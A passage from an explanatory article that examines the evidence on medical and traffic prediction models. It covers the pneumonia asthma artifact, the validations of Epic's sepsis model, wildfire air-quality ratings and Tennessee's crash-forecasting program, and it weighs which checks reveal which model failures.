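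The accuracy they gave up was probably much less than 0.09. The figures of 0.86 and 0.77 match the results that Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, report for 686 test patients. The outcome there was death, a severe complication or an emergency admission to intensive care. The AUCs depended on the number of patients in the training data:

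| Training patients | Logistic regression | If-then rules | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.818 | 0.814 | 0.836 |
| 800 | 0.829 | 0.839 | 0.862 |
| 1,200 | 0.828 | 0.823 | 0.866 |
| 1,601 | 0.774 | 0.851 | 0.863 |

The regression performed much worse when it had the most data, which the researchers think may be due to how they selected its inputs. The final version had 102 inputs but only about 184 bad outcomes in its training data, if these were as common there as in the test data. The readable rules scored within 0.012 of the network, a difference that was not statistically significant.

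The asthma rule also seems to come from a different dataset. The final 35 rules in the 2005 study use 22 inputs, and asthma is not one of them. The project's other dataset covered 14,199 patients at 78 hospitals, and on it Caruana and colleagues put the network's lead over regression at only about 0.02. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models on those records by counting deaths among the patients each model predicted would survive. The models' error rates were all within one percentage point of each other, even though one of the regressions had ten parameters and the network had about 600. A difference of one point still matters when the rates are this low.

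Every patient in the larger dataset was in hospital. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) applied the rule learner to these records and warned, in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, that any model built from those records assumes that patients at low risk in hospital would also be at low risk at home. That assumption is false for asthma patients. A careful reader of the data description could therefore have foreseen this kind of problem without looking at any model, but the rules showed which patients it affected.

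The 2005 study made a similar assumption when it estimated the benefits of its network. The network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, whereas doctors had treated 280 at home, and five patients in each group had a bad outcome. The study estimated that US hospitals could save about $1.5 billion a year. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have done at home. For the same reason, the asthma case does not show how many patients the network would have harmed.

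### The same patients in an additive model

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a GAM with ten two-input interactions to the larger pneumonia dataset. They also used this type of model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. The AUCs were:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
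| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GAM with interactions | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The pneumonia test set contained about 450 deaths, so each pneumonia AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.01, and the order of the models could be due to chance. The readmission test set had more than 100,000 patients. On that set, the AUC of plain regression was about 0.03 lower than that of the best black-box model, and the AUC of the additive model with interactions was almost the same as the black-box model's.

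The new pneumonia model again predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The model's curves cannot confirm this, so someone would have to investigate before changing them. The odd shape of the heart rate curve led the researchers to discover that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Hospitals had apparently treated those rates as normal and entered them as zero.

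The pneumonia model has 56 terms, few enough for a doctor to look through. The readmission model has more than 4,000, so Caruana and colleagues instead examined three patients and the six terms that added most to each one's risk. That kind of check could easily miss a dangerous pattern that affected only a few patients.

Whether the asthma term is an error depends on what the model is used for. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana points out that the unrepaired model works well for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under the care patients normally receive. Asthma patients do die less often under that care. Similarly, if an agency has put barriers on all its sharpest bends, a crash model may correctly forecast few crashes there, but that does not mean the barriers are unnecessary.

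### A secret regression for sepsis

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model to warn hospital staff which patients are likely to develop it. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. It was a penalised logistic regression, which is simple enough to interpret, but like COMPAS it was a black box because its developer kept the details secret.

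Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its documentation. According to Physician's Weekly (2021), the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis but raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays, so only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

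Part of the gap comes from the two sides defining sepsis differently. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not meaningful to hospitals or patients. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the doctor may learn nothing new from an alert based on that order. Anyone who could read the list of inputs could have raised this objection before a hospital started using the model.

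The model's accuracy varied widely between hospitals, which reading its formula would not have shown. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range. The Michigan result, though good evidence about Michigan, is therefore a poor guide to any other hospital. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once.

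In 2022 Epic released a second version, which is a boosted tree ensemble. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems:

| | Version 1 (regression) | Version 2 (boosted trees) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Precision when recall is 60% | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

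The second version did better at every site, with results close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But the difference between the versions does not measure how much the first lost by being a regression, because Epic had also addressed earlier criticisms of the method and each health system had tuned the second version on its own past patients. The study did not include a regression with the same improvements, which might have closed much of the gap.

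The second version still produces many false alarms, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. It also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, and the study excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so 60% recall among the rest means the model flagged only about 42% of all cases in time. The score needed for 60% recall ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases or raise far more alarms than it expected.

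By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not measure whether either version reduces deaths.

### Air quality during wildfires

Rudin also mentions pollution models that described highly polluted air as safe to breathe. Her example is BreezoMeter, a proprietary model whose air-quality ratings Google displayed during California's 2018 wildfires. People who trusted a wrong rating might have gone outside without a mask.

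The wrong ratings in this example could have come from a faulty formula, or from a correct one if a sensor failed or its readings arrived late. Publishing the formula would help outsiders find only errors in the formula itself. Comparing the ratings with nearby monitors could reveal either problem within hours, without anyone having to understand the model. A few wrong ratings do not show how accurate the model was over a whole fire season, or whether a readable model would have done better with the same data.

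### Which checks reveal which failures

| Failure | Reading the model | Testing it on past records | Monitoring it in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma appears to lower risk | Reveals it | Misses it | Reveals it only after hospitals send asthma patients home |
| Antibiotic orders help to predict sepsis | Reveals it | Reveals it if the test counts only alerts that come before treatment | Reveals it if staff record what they already suspected |
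| The developer's definition of sepsis is imprecise | Misses it unless the documentation gives the definition | Reveals it if doctors define the outcome independently | Reveals it if doctors review cases |
| The model is less accurate at some hospitals | Misses it | Reveals it if the records come from those hospitals | Reveals it |
| A sensor fails | Misses it | Misses it | Reveals it |

The asthma pattern is the best argument for readable models in these cases, because the other checks either miss it or find it too late. Of the three checks, only monitoring can catch changes that happen after a model is adopted, such as a new way of recording injuries or a broken sensor. So an agency with a readable crash model still has to compare the model's predictions with later crashes.

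### Crash forecasts for Tennessee's highway patrol

Police have used crash forecasts to plan patrols for more than a decade. The Tennessee Highway Patrol launched its program, Crash Reduction Analyzing Statistical History (CRASH), statewide in late 2013. It combines data on crashes, traffic citations, weather and special events such as football games. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Troopers Use Big Data to Predict Crash Sites* (2017) puts the cost at $263,000 to set up and about $125,000 a year to run.

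Troopers see a map on their car computer that shows the likelihood of a serious or fatal crash in each six-by-seven-mile area for each four-hour period of the day. According to WPLN's *Tennessee Sheriffs Will Receive Technology That Can Help Predict Fatal Crashes*, the program also estimates the likelihood that a crash will involve drugs or alcohol. That estimate could help a supervisor choose between a sobriety checkpoint and a speed patrol. The published descriptions don't mention the program showing why an area is rated dangerous on a particular evening.

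The type of model is also unclear. Atlas of Surveillance's *Tennessee Highway Patrol* names IBM as the system's creator, and the US Department of Transportation's *Crash Prediction Model for Tennessee Showed Response Time Savings* (2025) mentions only commercially available statistical software. The system could be a regression or a tree ensemble, and either would be a black box to a trooper who sees only the map.

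Webber (2014), in *Tennessee uses software to predict crashes*, reports an accuracy of about 72% after six months, and later accounts give about 70%. These figures mean little without a definition of accuracy. Tennessee covers about 42,000 square miles, so the map has roughly 1,000 areas and makes about 6,000 forecasts a day. In 2015, 962 people died on the state's roads, fewer than three a day. A map that never predicted a fatal crash would have been right in more than 99.9% of its forecasts. If 70% is instead the share of serious crashes that happened in areas marked as dangerous, its value depends on how much of the state the map marked, and a map of the busiest roads might do as well.

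Evidence about the program's effects is equally weak. Road deaths in Tennessee fell from 995 in 2013 to 962 in 2015, then rose to 1,042 in 2016. Two yearly totals of about this size would typically differ by around 44 through chance alone, so the fall of 33 could easily be chance. The fall looks better against the national trend, as deaths across the country rose by 7% between 2013 and 2015. But traffic, the economy and other safety measures also differ between states, and in 2016 Tennessee's deaths rose about as fast as the nation's. WPLN notes that nobody can attribute the improvements directly to the program.

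The patrol's average response time fell from 37 minutes in 2012 to 25 in 2016. This is a larger change, but 2012 was more than a year before the program began, and there is no comparison group. The Department of Transportation also describes a simulation using records from 2017 to 2020, in which a predictive model shortened response times by 19% on average when 20 roadside assistance trucks were available. The simulation did not estimate how many crashes patrols would prevent.

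Pew also reports that a trooper ticketed a woman for driving without a seat belt in January 2014. About four hours later her car left the road, flew over a bridge and landed in a frozen pond. She appeared uninjured, and told him she had been wearing her belt only because of the ticket. The trooper said he would not have been there without the software. The story illustrates how a ticket can save a life, but it is not evidence that the map chose a better place than an experienced trooper would have. Senior officers told Pew that some veterans are reluctant to use the forecasts because they think they already know where crashes happen.

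Other states followed with their own systems. Indiana put its map online for the public in November 2016, showing the forecast and the dates and causes of earlier crashes. A driver or trooper can therefore compare a forecast with the local record, but cannot tell from the record how the model used it. The Indiana State Police had not yet evaluated the program when Pew reported on it.

### Testing whether crash forecasts prevent crashes

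None of these accounts includes a controlled estimate of crashes avoided. To get one, a highway patrol could randomly assign each district, each week, either the model's map or a simple map of past crashes at the same hour and on the same weekday. Patrol hours would need to be the same with either map, because extra patrols might reduce crashes wherever they went. The evaluators should count crashes across the whole district, in case drivers slow down near a patrol car and speed up afterwards.

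Such a trial would need about 6,300 crashes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% reduction, and more if the counts vary more than a Poisson model assumes. Tennessee has about 1,000 road deaths a year, so a trial that counted only deaths would take more than 12 years, but one that counted all injury crashes would be practical.

The same design could test whether transparency helps prevent crashes. All troopers would get the same forecasts, but some would see only the map, while others would also see the main reasons for each forecast, such as rain or late-night drinking. If the reasons helped troopers choose a better response, crashes should fall further in the second group.

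The patrol would also need to keep measuring the model's accuracy, which is difficult if the program works. When patrols prevent crashes in areas marked as dangerous, the forecasts for those areas look wrong. The tickets troopers write in those areas also go back into the model as data. Leaving a few randomly chosen high-risk periods without extra patrols would show how many crashes happen when nobody acts on the forecast.
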